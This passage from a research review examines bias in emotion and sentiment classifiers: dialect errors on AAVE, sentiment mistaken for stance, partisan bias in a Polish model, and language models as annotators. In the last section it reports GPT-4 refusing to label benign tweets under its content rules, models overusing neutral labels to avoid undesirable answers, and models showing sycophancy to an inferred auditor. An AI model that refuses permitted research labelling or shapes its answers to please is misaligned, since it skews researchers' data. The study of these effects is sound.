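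### How the errors change a chart of public anger

When a classifier's error rates are known, one can calculate how much anger it will report in a group:

observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

The first part counts angry tweets that the classifier finds, and the second counts tweets it wrongly calls angry. Suppose 20% of tweets are truly angry in both dialects, and the classifier finds 80% of those. With SpanEmo's false positive rates, it reports

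- ordinary tweets: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.36
- AAVE-dense tweets: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.64

With SpanEmo's error rates, two equally angry groups appear to differ by 28 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini's error rates of about 7% and 21%, the false gap shrinks to about 11 points, even though the ratio between them is higher than SpanEmo's. The size of the gap depends on the difference between the two error rates, so the ratio alone can mislead.

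Each political camp posts a mix of AAVE-dense and other tweets, which reduces the effect. If 30% of one side's tweets and 5% of the other's were AAVE-dense, SpanEmo would label 44% of the first side's tweets and 37% of the second's as angry. That seven-point gap is still large enough for a newspaper to report that one side is angrier.

Dorn and colleagues' published error rates imply that the reference labels marked anger in close to half of the AAVE-dense tweets and about an eighth of the others, so the assumption of equal anger doesn't hold in their sample. Selecting tweets with more swearing and counting a single strong vote as enough for an anger label probably explain some of this difference. If SpanEmo's recall was 91% in both halves, it would have produced a gap of about 42 percentage points, compared with about 35 in the reference labels. Most of the apparent difference in this sample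 was therefore already in the in-group's own labels. The sample wasn't meant to represent all AAVE speakers, so it doesn't show how angry they are in general.

A researcher can also run the formula backwards to estimate the true share:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the AAVE-dense tweets in the first example, this gives (0.64 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60), or 20%, which is the correct rate. But if the false positive rate were 58%, the result would be 27%, and at 62% it would be 11%. Dorn and colleagues' sample can't determine the false positive rate that precisely. Using a classifier with lower error rates is much better than correcting the output of a bad one.

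Word lists, by contrast, tend to miss anger. The NRC lexicon, which links English words to eight emotions, found only 15% of the angry tweets in Dorn and colleagues' sample. *I Been Taking Adderall Mixing it With Lean* studies how Black Twitter users write about taking prescription stimulants without a prescription. The study used the NRC lexicon and dropped every tweet in which the lexicon found no emotion, about a third of its data. If the lexicon misses emotions that people express in AAVE, this rule removes tweets by the writers whose language the lexicon handles worst.

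### Anger and hope in Black Lives Matter tweets

These errors matter especially for Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black Americans, because its opponents have long portrayed Black protesters as angry and violent. *An analysis of emotions and the prominence of positivity in #BlackLivesMatter tweets* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2022) examines 34 million tweets from the weeks after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020.

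They worried that ordinary tools would mislabel the emotions in the debate. The NRC lexicon, for instance, links "police" with trust, which is a poor guide to a protest against the police. They trained BERT on GoEmotions and on 15,000 tweets about hurricanes, then adapted it in two steps. They first trained it to predict hidden words in unlabelled protest tweets, and then trained it on 300 of these tweets that volunteers had labelled for emotion. On 300 further tweets, the adapted model generally did better than the unadapted one and than LIWC, a word list used in earlier research on the movement.

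Anger was the most common emotion, appearing in more than 40% of tweets throughout the period. But this figure combines protesters' anger at the police with other people's anger at the protesters. When Field and colleagues separated tweets by hashtag, tweets supporting the movement had more positive emotion, and less anger and disgust, than tweets opposing it. States with more protests per county also had a higher share of positive tweets (r = 0.48) and a lower share of angry ones (r about −0.4). The study can't show whether hopeful people protested more or protests made people hopeful.

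Hashtags are an imperfect measure of stance. In a hand-labelled sample, 83% of tweets with a supportive hashtag did support the movement, but these hashtags appeared in only 29% of all supportive tweets. Of tweets with an opposing hashtag, 63% did oppose the movement, and these hashtags appeared in less than 5% of all opposing tweets. The comparison therefore covers people who chose to signal a side, and they may also have chosen their tone deliberately.

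The emotion categories also make the result more likely. "Positivity" combines 16 finer emotions, including approval, while "anger" combines four, including disapproval. Approval and disapproval are opinions, so some of the gap between the camps could reflect stance rather than emotion. The labels also cover emotions that a tweet arouses in its readers, not just those its writer expresses.

False anger labels on AAVE are unlikely to explain Field and colleagues' finding that supporters looked less angry than opponents. The model they used may well make this error, since adapting a model to a topic doesn't necessarily teach it a dialect. But if supporters used more AAVE than opponents, the error would make supporters look angrier.

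Later studies give a more negative picture of similar debates. Okpala, Cheng and Elelu (2025), in *Analyzing Offensive Content and Emotional Dynamics in Black Lives Matter Discourse*, classified over 20 million tweets and found that negative emotions were the most common. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) also report mostly negative emotions, such as anger and disgust, in 3.5 million tweets from a decade of campaigns that included #BlackLivesMatter and #AllLivesMatter. Neither result contradicts Field and colleagues, who also found that anger was the most common emotion when they combined both sides. Their 34 million tweets can suggest an angry debate or a hopeful movement, depending on whether the researcher separates the sides.

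A single sentiment score makes this harder to see. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* compares tweets about the 2014 unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown, with tweets about same-sex marriage. The study used SentiStrength, a program that gives each text a positive and a negative score, and found more negative than positive language about Ferguson and the reverse about same-sex marriage. One would expect people to write more negatively about a killing than about a wedding, so the difference is weak evidence about the temperament of either movement. Some of the anger at the killing may also be apt in Srinivasan's sense.

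Pew Research Center (2023) compared the vocabulary of supporters and opponents. Supportive tweets often included "together", "justice" and "change", but also "brutality" and "murder". Opposing tweets often included "riot", "looting" and "criminal". A sentiment tool would probably score "murder" and "looting" as similarly negative, although supporters used the first to accuse the police and opponents used the second to accuse the protesters.

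## Political loyalty in sentiment scores

Opposing sides can get similar sentiment scores, as with "murder" and "looting", and a single side can get opposite ones. *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives two messages in favour of wearing masks against COVID-19. One is warm and describes every mask as "a badge of honor", while the other expresses grief that it is "heartbreaking to see the impact of not wearing masks". A sentiment classifier would be right to score the first as positive and the second as negative, but anyone who read those scores as opinions about masks would count one supporter and one opponent.

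People can oppose something cheerfully. *Stance Detection* (2023) gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which has positive sentiment but a negative stance towards Trump. Stance also depends on the target. The same sentence is against Trump but in favour of the election result that removed him, and its sentiment is positive in both cases.

The sentiment of a political post often doesn't match its stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) examines a standard set of tweets labelled for both. About 35% of the tweets in favour of their target were positive, as were 33% of the tweets against it. Many political posts also have no strong tone. *A Social Media Analysis of Discourse on the Israel–Palestine Conflict on Telegram* (2026) notes that even activist sources post mostly neutral text, because much of it reports events. A channel could therefore consistently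 score as neutral even if it reported only one side's casualties.

### When sentiment stands in for stance

Bestvater and Monroe's *Sentiment is Not Stance* examines what happens when researchers use sentiment to measure opinion. One of its cases is the Women's March of January 2017, a protest held the day after Donald Trump became president. Two coders labelled nearly 20,000 tweets about it.

| | Positive language | Negative language |
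|---|---|---|
| Approves of the march | 13,242 | 3,723 |
| Opposes the march | 494 | 2,153 |

A researcher who counted positive tweets as support would report 70% support, but the true figure for these tweets is about 87%. People who approved of the march wrote 63% of the negative tweets. Many of them supported the march because they were angry about the election or afraid of losing rights.

Sentiment did not help distinguish support from opposition in tweets about Brett Kavanaugh, whom the Senate confirmed to the Supreme Court in 2018 after hearings on an accusation of sexual assault. Supporters were angry about the delay and opponents about his possible confirmation. Among 3,660 hand-labelled tweets, 74% of those supporting him and 77% of those opposing him were negative. The table shows how well three tools predicted the coders' labels, where guessing would score about 0.5.

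| Tool | F1 for sentiment | F1 for stance |
|---|---|---|
| VADER | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| BERT trained on sentiment labels | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| BERT trained on stance labels | 0.58 | 0.94 |

A more accurate sentiment model doesn't solve the problem. When Bestvater and Monroe used the sentiment-trained BERT to measure approval of Kavanaugh, liberals and conservatives seemed to approve of him about equally. When they used the stance-trained BERT, conservatives appeared far more likely to approve, which matched the hand labels.

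The coders also agreed more on stance than on sentiment. On 200 Kavanaugh tweets that both labelled, kappa was 0.95 for stance and 0.30 for sentiment. In all 38 disagreements about sentiment, the first coder chose positive and the second chose negative. One of these tweets congratulated Kavanaugh because he had "won yourself another investigation". The first coder labelled the literal wording and the second the sarcastic meaning, although both knew that the writer opposed Kavanaugh. The first coder called 49 tweets positive and the second only 11, so the measured mood of this debate depended heavily on who labelled the tweets.

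Researchers who want to know people's opinions should therefore train a classifier on stance labels. This takes more work because each new target needs its own labels, but the labels measure what these researchers want to know, and in these two cases they were also more reliable.

### How an annotator's stance can affect a sentiment label

Sentiment is the right measure for political questions about tone, such as whether a newspaper writes more negatively about one party than another. But the annotators' own political views can distort the scores.

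Suppose five annotators rate the valence of a tweet about a politician on a five-point scale that runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 25. If three of them dislike the politician enough to rate the tweet one step too low, the average falls by 3/5 × 25, or 15 points. If the tweet's other words don't explain the low score, and other tweets with the same name also have low scores, a model trained on these labels learns that the name itself is negative. It will then give a lower score to any sentence that contains the name. This happens only if the annotators lean one way overall, since equal numbers of admirers and critics would roughly cancel out.

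*High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which coders were more likely to think a sentence supported immigration if they believed it came from a left-wing party. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examines the opposite inference, from tone to politics. Positive treatment of Democratic figures led both human experts and language models to place a news article further left, and positive treatment of Republican figures led them to place it further right. The effect was significant for partisan topics, such as Hillary Clinton and the Republican Party, but not for general topics such as elections.

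### An audit of a Polish model

Plisiecki and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in a model their own laboratory had built to score emotion in Polish political texts. The laboratory had collected about 1.2 million posts by journalists, politicians, campaign groups and ordinary users, and selected 10,000, mostly for their emotional words. Twenty psychology students labelled them, with five students rating each text. The students' average age was 24, and 80% were women. They were told to rate the emotion they read in the text, not their own reaction to it. The model was good by the usual standard, as its valence scores on test texts correlated with the students' average ratings at 0.87.

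The audit was a substitution test, which replaces one word or name in a sentence and measures how the score changes. Plisiecki and colleagues took the names of 24 politicians from opinion polls in autumn 2023. The model scored each name on its own, in everyday sentences (the politician goes to the store for groceries), and in political sentences (the politician criticises the government's foreign policy). An unbiased model would give the grocery sentence the same score whichever politician it named.

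The table shows how many points higher opposition politicians scored than politicians from the United Right, the conservative coalition then in government. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the differences are adjusted for gender. The last column comes from a second model, which Plisiecki and colleagues trained without the 459 texts that named any of these politicians.

| Party | Names alone | Everyday sentences | Political sentences | Names alone, second model |
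|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civic Coalition (centre) | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Third Way (centre-right) | 5.7 | 9.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Confederation (right to far right) | 6.2 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| New Left (left) | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Variance that party and gender explain | 66.5% | 52.0% | 66.2% | 42.1% |

The percentages in the bottom row are inflated because the regressions use five predictors for only 22 names, as two politicians never appeared in the training texts. Five sets of random numbers would explain about 24% of the variance in 22 scores. Still, 66.5% is well above that, and the probability of such a result by chance was 0.008 in a permutation test.

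A shift of a few points hardly matters for a single text, but it can mislead a researcher who compares averages over thousands of texts. Plisiecki and colleagues put the largest effect of a name at about six points, or half a standard deviation, which implies a standard deviation of about 12. If a researcher compared 10,000 texts about the government with 10,000 about the Civic Coalition, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be 12 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.17 points. A false gap of 2.3 points would be more than 13 times that, and the researcher would probably report it with great confidence.

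Removing the 459 texts, less than 6% of the training set, reduced the Civic Coalition's lead in scores for names alone from 5.8 points to 1.6. Scores for the names of male politicians from the governing United Right rose from 45.4 to 49.5, while those for their Civic Coalition counterparts stayed at about 51. The removed texts had apparently been lowering the United Right scores.

### Did the annotators cause the gap?

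Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the students' labels caused a substantial part of the bias. But removing a text removes its wording as well as its label. If most posts about the government were angry, a model could learn to associate ministers' names with anger even if the labels were fair. This is quite possible because the sources include not only journalists and politicians from several camps but also groups that had publicly opposed the government, such as the Women's Strike, which led protests against restrictions on abortion.

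To rule this out, the researchers added the average valence rating of the texts that mentioned each politician to the regression. The Civic Coalition's lead barely changed, from 5.8 points to 5.7. However, the ratings came from the same 20 students. If they marked down texts about the government, the average would fall just as it would if the texts were harsher, so this control can't separate biased labels from negative wording.

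Controlling for how much Poles trusted each politician in polls is more informative. A gap of 5.4 points remained, so the model wasn't simply reproducing national opinion. But this doesn't show that the gap came from the students, since the people who wrote the posts weren't a representative sample of Poles either.

The results are also uncertain because there were few names, and a typical politician appeared in only eight or nine of the training texts, so a few unusual posts could move a score. The only two women, Beata Szydło and Elżbieta Witek, both belonged to the ruling coalition, and the model scored them nearly ten points above their male colleagues. They also scored above the average man in the Civic Coalition, which is hard to explain by dislike of the government. Without the adjustment for gender, the party differences just miss the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

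The students' own politics don't clearly match the scores. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the audit, reports a short questionnaire that 15 of the 20 students answered. All 15 agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, 13 of them strongly, but they were split on whether the government should reduce income differences. The Confederation's names scored about three points higher than the New Left's, though one would expect annotators with these views to favour the New Left.

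The preprint's explanation is that the students' hostility to the government was stronger than their left-wing or right-wing leanings. This fits the table, where every opposition party scores above the government. But neither question asked about the government, and the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the scores. They also suggest that supporters of different opposition parties resemble each other more than their parties' programmes do. The Confederation's score may not need an explanation, because the preprint's list has only two of its politicians and the margin of error puts their lead anywhere from about zero to 13 points. The published article moves the questionnaire to an appendix and calls it "only tentative evidence".

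Researchers could settle the question fairly cheaply by hiding the politicians' names in the 459 texts, asking new annotators to label them, then putting the names back and retraining the model. If the gap disappeared, the original labels would be the cause. If it remained, the wording or the language model's earlier training would be more likely.

The audit shows that the model scored politicians differently by party, and it gives good reason to think that the 459 texts contributed. It is plausible but unproven that the annotators' loyalties were responsible. Users can decide whether to trust the model on Polish politics without knowing the cause, but anyone who wants to repair it needs to know, because new annotators won't help if the problem is the wording.

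### A test with annotators of known parties

In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) had one Democrat, one Republican and one Independent label each of 2,000 YouTube comments about COVID-19 vaccines, a subject that sharply divides American parties. The 201 annotators judged whether somebody in the comment regretted a vaccination, whether the person was vaccinated, and whether the comment was about the writer, another particular person or nobody specific.

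The researchers used a chi-square test, which measures how far the three groups' answers differ from those expected if party made no difference.

| Judgement | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the comment is about | 22.9 | 0.0001 |
| Whether the person is vaccinated | 1.7 | 0.43 |
| Whether the person regrets it | 3.1 | 0.21 |

Annotators' party affected whom they thought a comment was about, but had no detectable effect on whether they saw regret in it. With 2,000 labels from each party, the test would probably have detected a difference of about five percentage points in how often annotators saw regret.

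Equal totals could hide disagreement if Democrats saw regret in one set of comments and Republicans saw it in another. Agreement between pairs of annotators gives little sign of this. Kappa for regret was 0.42 between Democrats and Republicans, 0.50 between Democrats and Independents, and 0.37 between Republicans and Independents. Republicans and Independents agreed least, but if party loyalty were the main source of disagreement, Democrats and Republicans should have.

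A classifier that Stanley and colleagues trained on the majority labels didn't clearly favour a party either. In the 398 comments where the annotators split two to one on regret, it agreed with the Democrat 56% of the time, the Republican 53% and the Independent 61%, differences that chance could explain.

This study is better evidence about annotators than the Polish audit because it compares people of known parties on the same texts. But it doesn't refute the audit's explanation. Regret is a narrower judgement than valence, and the researchers defined it with examples of explicit and implicit regret. Many of the comments are also stories about somebody's health and involve no politician. Both results could hold if loyalty affects labels mainly when a text names a politician or party. The research on party cues and immigration also suggests this, though no study here tests it directly for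 sentiment.

### Can developers remove the bias?

Plisiecki and colleagues don't recommend removing texts that name politicians, even though it narrowed the gap in their model. Developers have to know which names matter, and they will miss some. After the removal, the training data still contained posts about the late president Lech Kaczyński, the twin brother of the ruling party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński. Removing names also doesn't prevent bias about political ideas. A model could learn from annotators' opinions to treat "abortion" or "border" as negative, and deleting every text about those subjects would leave it unable to analyse them.

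Plisiecki (2024), in *Eradicating Social Biases in Sentiment Analysis using Semantic Blinding*, proposed hiding the words from the part of the model that learns from labelled texts. It works in three steps:

1. One model gives each word an emotion score.
2. A grammar program maps how the words relate, for example that "not" modifies "happy".
3. A neural network combines the scores and the grammar into a score for the whole text, without seeing the words themselves.

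The network can't learn from the students' ratings that a particular politician is bad, because its input never includes the name. But it is less accurate than a standard model. On the Polish texts, its valence scores correlated with the students' ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.88 for the standard model and 0.57 for a lexicon. It also handles some negations wrongly. On a scale from 0 to 1, "I am happy, and tall" scored 0.69, but "I am happy, and not tall" scored 0.43, the same as "I am not happy".

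The journal version of the article, *Reducing social biases in text-based emotion prediction using semantic blinding* (Plisiecki, 2026), replaced "Eradicating" in the title with "Reducing", which describes the results more accurately. The Civic Coalition's lead for names alone fell to 0.9 points, and none of the party differences was significant. But the standard error was 3.7 points, so a gap as large as the original 5.8 remains possible, and Plisiecki acknowledges that the test may have missed a real bias. Two further tests found a significant reduction of about 78%, but they make the same comparison in two forms, so they count as one piece of evidence.

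Bias can also return through the word scores in the first step. These come from a language model that was trained on people's ratings of single words and also predicts scores for unrated words, which can include surnames. When the text is only a name, this step is the only source of differences between politicians. Within parties, politicians' scores varied about twice as much as they did in the original model. The blinded model may therefore treat parties more fairly but individuals more arbitrarily. Giving every personal name the same neutral score would fix this, though it wouldn't help with words such as "abortion".

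Balancing the annotator pool addresses bias in the labels directly. Plisiecki objects that developers may balance the pool on some traits and overlook another that matters. The Polish case supports this objection. If hostility to the government caused the gap, a pool with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing opposition supporters would have shared the same bias. For a study of party conflict, party is an obvious trait to balance first, and doing so need not be expensive. Stanley and colleagues paid their 201 annotators $4 each, or about $800 in total. Using a language model as the annotator wouldn't avoid political bias, since He and colleagues found that such models' emotional tone on COVID-19 was closer to liberals' than to conservatives'.

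The preprint of the audit recommends lexicons as an "ideologically neutral alternative". A reasonable argument for this is that people who rate single words can't mark down a sentence because of who it is about. Anyone can also read a lexicon and correct a suspicious score, which is much harder with a trained model. But word ratings also carry social assumptions. Researchers have found age bias in lexicons, and the NRC lexicon links "police" with trust. The published article claims only that lexicons are less prone to bias, and it warns against assuming they are free of it.

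Sentiment scores are also often inaccurate. Bestvater and Monroe tested VADER and Lexicoder, a lexicon for political texts, on survey answers that mentioned Trump. Each tool scored about half of the answers as neither positive nor negative. Of the Kavanaugh tweets they did score, Lexicoder rated 22% positive and VADER 42%. Neither figure necessarily reflects anyone's politics, but a researcher who chose VADER could make the debate look much more positive.

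A lexicon is more useful as a check on a trained model than as a replacement. If the model scores posts about the government as more negative than posts about the opposition but the lexicon doesn't, the researcher should swap the politicians' names in a sample of posts and see whether the model's scores change.

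## Labels supplied by language models

A researcher who can't afford annotators can ask a language model for the labels instead. Some researchers report the model's labels directly as results, and others train a smaller classifier on them. In both cases, they treat the model's reading of a text as the correct answer.

### How a model takes the annotators' place

The researcher writes a prompt, sends it to the model with each text, and has a program read the reply. The prompt usually contains an instruction, a list of permitted labels and a required output format. It may also include a few labelled examples.

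Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 label the emotions in tweets. Their prompt described the model as "an emotionally-intelligent and empathetic agent", listed 11 emotions, and asked for all the ones the writer expressed. The model had to choose only emotions it was reasonably confident about, answer "neutral" if none was clear, and reply with only the list.

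Niu and colleagues modelled the prompt's wording on instructions for human annotators, so it carries over some of the norms in those instructions. For example, the default to neutral is the GoEmotions rule, which can lead to restrained writing being labelled as unemotional. Labelled examples would carry over more norms, because they show the model how someone decided similar cases.

A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next word. Researchers usually set its "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word every time. Even if the model had learned that 60% of readers would call a post angry and 40% would call it sad, it would output "anger" on every run, and the minority's reading would be lost, as in a majority vote.

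### Where norms can enter

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and in doing so it picks up the writers' habits of describing people. Tests that swap politicians' names within the same sentence give some idea of the effect. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. Seven models labelled the sentiment towards each politician as positive, neutral or negative in six languages.

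The researchers measured inconsistency with entropy. If p_k is the share of names for which a model chooses label k, the entropy of a sentence is −Σ p_k log p_k. It is 0 if every name gets the same label and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if half get "positive" and half get "neutral". Every combination of model and language had some inconsistency. In the same sentences, politicians from the left to the centre got more positive labels on average, and those on the right and far right got more negative ones. Replacing real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it.

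Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, extended the test to 16 models and about 1.9 billion data points, and again found bias against right-wing politicians. Larger models were more biased. Models with instruction tuning (later training in following instructions) were less biased than models without it, so some of the bias was present before that training and most likely came from the text the models were first trained on. The bias score compares each name with the average name in the same sentence, then divides the difference by the spread between names. It shows which politicians a model favours, but not how many labels would change.

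*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tests models on votes instead of sentiment, and reports that changing the party credited with a motion changed how models voted on it. GPT-4o-mini was consistently negative towards right-wing parties in the Netherlands, Norway and Spain.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers. This can teach a model to avoid harsh or one-sided replies, which may be welcome in conversation but is a fault in an annotator. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label 280 tweets by their stance on abortion. In the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets opposed abortion. Mistral and Qwen each labeled 43.9% as opposed, and Zephyr 27.9%. All three overused the neutral label, which would make the debate look much less one-sided than it was.

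Kotte suspects that the models were avoiding socially undesirable answers. They may also have missed opposition that a tweet only implied. The three models differ in their base model, mix of training data and later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results, though not predictably. When Kotte added language about safety and fairness, Mistral's estimate of opposition fell from 43.9% to 37.1%. Letting the models reason before answering raised Mistral's estimate to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave political questionnaires to six leading models and varied only the prompt's description of the person asking. All six leaned left by default, but part of the measured lean came from the models adapting to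 the kind of person they inferred was asking. If the same happens in labelling, a researcher who describes the project in the prompt could influence the labels.

Developers decide which texts a model will handle. In Niu and colleagues' study, GPT-4 refused to label 4.5% of the tweets and 2.6% of the GoEmotions comments because of its content rules. If the refused texts are angrier than the rest, the remaining labels understate how common anger is.

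The choice of model can reverse the direction of an error. In Kotte's tests, Mistral labelled 75% of a sample of tweets as hate speech, while the reference labels marked 43%. Zephyr's total matched the reference at 43%, but only because two kinds of error cancelled out, which a comparison of totals would not have revealed. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

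### Exaggerated reactions to political tone

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* measures how strongly the tone of a news article affects judgements of its politics. Experts at AllSides, which rates the political slant of news, labelled 9,830 articles as left, centre or right. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o-mini and a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on the experts' labels labelled the same articles.

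The analysis scores left as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2. It estimates how much an article's label changes as its sentiment towards a topic rises, controlling for the topics the article covers. For articles that discuss both Donald Trump and politics in general, it compares the 25th and 75th percentiles of sentiment towards Trump.

| Source of the ideology labels | Shift to the right as sentiment towards Trump rises |
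|---|---|
| AllSides experts | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini with extra training | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.32 |

The experts' figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.27, so this example alone doesn't establish the exaggeration. But the two models without extra training also showed the largest effects for other partisan topics, usually in the same direction as the experts' labels. A researcher using such a model could correctly find that praise for Trump makes an article seem more right-wing, but report an effect two or three times too large.

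Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this problem. Llama matched the experts' labels slightly better than the untrained GPT-4o-mini did, with an F1 of 0.55 against 0.50, but it exaggerated more. Llama also supplied the sentiment scores for the whole study, so its ideology labels may follow those scores unusually closely. That doesn't directly explain GPT-4o-mini's exaggeration, though the two models may have similar tendencies.

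### Cultural tests

In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) warned early on that language models' emotional norms were mainly Western. They put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as how you would feel if guests kept their shoes on in your home. Eight volunteers, two each for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, rated how well the answers matched what a native speaker would say.

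In a study by Havaldar and colleagues, language models' answers scored best in English. Questions about life in China or Japan got more appropriate answers when they were asked in English and named the country than when they were asked in Chinese or Japanese. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 answered in Japanese like an American who spoke the language but didn't know the culture.

The researchers also compared how models represent 271 emotion words. When separate models handled English and Japanese, the distances between emotions were almost unrelated across the two languages, with an average correlation of 0.06. In one multilingual model, the correlation was 0.49. They took this as a sign that the model's representations of Japanese emotions had become more like its English ones. But the two languages could also resemble each other because both reflect the quirks of the same model.

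Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, built a much larger test, with 10,962 items in seven languages. Each item describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, and the task is to choose which of 14 emotions a person in it would feel. At least five native speakers labelled each item, and the majority's choice counted as the correct answer. The table shows the accuracy of three of the 17 models on the 1,166 text-only items in each language. Random guessing would score about 7%.

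| Language | GPT-4o | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54% | 62% | 58% |
| Arabic | 47% | 50% | 51% |
| Chinese | 40% | 48% | 43% |
| Hindi | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| Japanese | 43% | 30% | 36% |
| Spanish | 45% | 34% | 53% |
| Swahili | 50% | 38% | 46% |

All three models did best in English. Cultural differences may partly explain their weaker results in other languages. Native speakers chose embarrassment or sadness for 34% of the Japanese items, while the models typically chose these emotions about 20 percentage points less often. The models more often chose more energetic emotions, such as surprise, anger or happiness. Some gaps may have other causes, but a shortage of Spanish text does not easily explain Claude's score of 34% in Spanish, and GPT-4o did nearly as well in Swahili as in English.

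The test is also harder than ordinary labelling. Dai and colleagues had three language models answer the candidate items and kept only those for which the models' answers differed between languages. This removed easy items with the same answer everywhere, but it also removed any item where people's feelings differ between cultures and the models' answers did not. The test may therefore leave out the cultural differences that the models' answers fail to reflect at all.

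*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on norms about showing emotion. It used an earlier survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in everyday situations. The emotions included "engaging" ones that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, and "disengaging" ones that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. The models answered the same questions in the role of a person from the US, Mexico or Chile, 190 times for each question.

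European Americans had reported expressing disengaging emotions more strongly than engaging ones, but all six models showed the opposite pattern. One table lists anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging, which contradicts the paper's text. This is probably just an error in the table, because the researchers reproduced the survey's human results with their own method. If the analysis of the models used the wrong grouping, however, the finding would be weaker.

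These newer results make it harder to describe the models' norms simply as Western. The models portrayed European Americans as too friendly, even though there is plenty of text about them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may favour such pleasant emotions. English prompts still work better, however. All six models matched the survey more closely overall when prompted in English rather than Spanish. On Dai and colleagues' Japanese items with pictures, Gemma 3 scored 44% with English prompts and 30% with Japanese ones. Both studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

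### Why agreement between models isn't enough

A common check is to have several models label the same texts and trust the labels they agree on. This works well when the models' errors are independent. For example, a majority vote of five such models, each right 70% of the time, is right about 84% of the time. But if all five make the same errors, the vote is right only 70% of the time, even though the models agree perfectly.

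Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that the models' ratings correlated at 0.72 on average with each other, but only at 0.47 with people's ratings. This is unsurprising when developers train models on overlapping text and reward similar kinds of answers. A researcher who compared the models only with each other would be reassured by their agreement and miss how much less they agree with people.

Asking one model repeatedly doesn't reproduce the variety of human answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues calculated how many points of a six-point scale each group effectively used, by raising e to the power of the answers' entropy. The result was 4.9 for people in the US and 2.8 for models imitating them. For most models, raising the temperature didn't make the answers more varied.

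### Models compared with liberals and conservatives

Models' own writing provides another kind of evidence. Zihao He and colleagues had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, 2,000 for each narrower topic, such as mask rules. They compared the emotions in these tweets with those in tweets by liberal and conservative users, estimating each user's politics from the news outlets that user shared.

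Their measure is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions. If P and Q are the shares of each emotion in two sets of tweets, and M is their average, the distance is

√(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose people's tweets are 60% angry and 40% optimistic, while a model's are 20% angry and 80% optimistic. The distance is about 0.35, and subtracting it from 1 gives an alignment of 0.65. He and colleagues also adjusted the distributions so that a difference between joy and love counted for less than one between joy and anger.

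Nearly all the models differed more from each political group than the groups differed from each other. Every model was closer to liberals on COVID-19, but there was no significant lean on abortion. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote about mask rules, the topic the researchers examined most closely, with much less anger and disgust and more optimism than people did, which is consistent with the models' distance from both groups.

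But these emotion shares came from SpanEmo, the classifier in Dorn and colleagues' audit. Zihao He and colleagues argue that its errors matter less in a comparison because they used it on both people's and models' tweets. That is true only if SpanEmo makes the same errors on both. Dorn and colleagues found that its rate of false anger labels varies with dialect, and it probably varies with swearing too. If people swear more than the models do, SpanEmo would exaggerate how much angrier people are. Differences in style between liberals and conservatives could also affect which group looks closer to a model.

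The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models date from 2023 or earlier. Repeating it with human labels for a sample of both kinds of tweet would show how much of the result depends on SpanEmo.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a model's default answers reflect the wrong norms, one could try telling it whose norms to use. Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tested this with ISEAR, a survey from the 1990s in which students described times they had felt one of seven emotions. They took 350 descriptions from each of 15 countries, all in English translation. Six models each labelled every description 15 times, once as a person from each country.

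The assigned nationality made little difference to GPT-4o's accuracy, which averaged between 0.72 and 0.75 for each of the 15 personas. Accuracy varied much more with the writer's country, from 0.62 for China to 0.80 for Austria and Malawi. Where the persona's nationality matched the writer's country, the published results average 0.74, the same as GPT-4o's overall average, so giving the model the writer's nationality had no general benefit.

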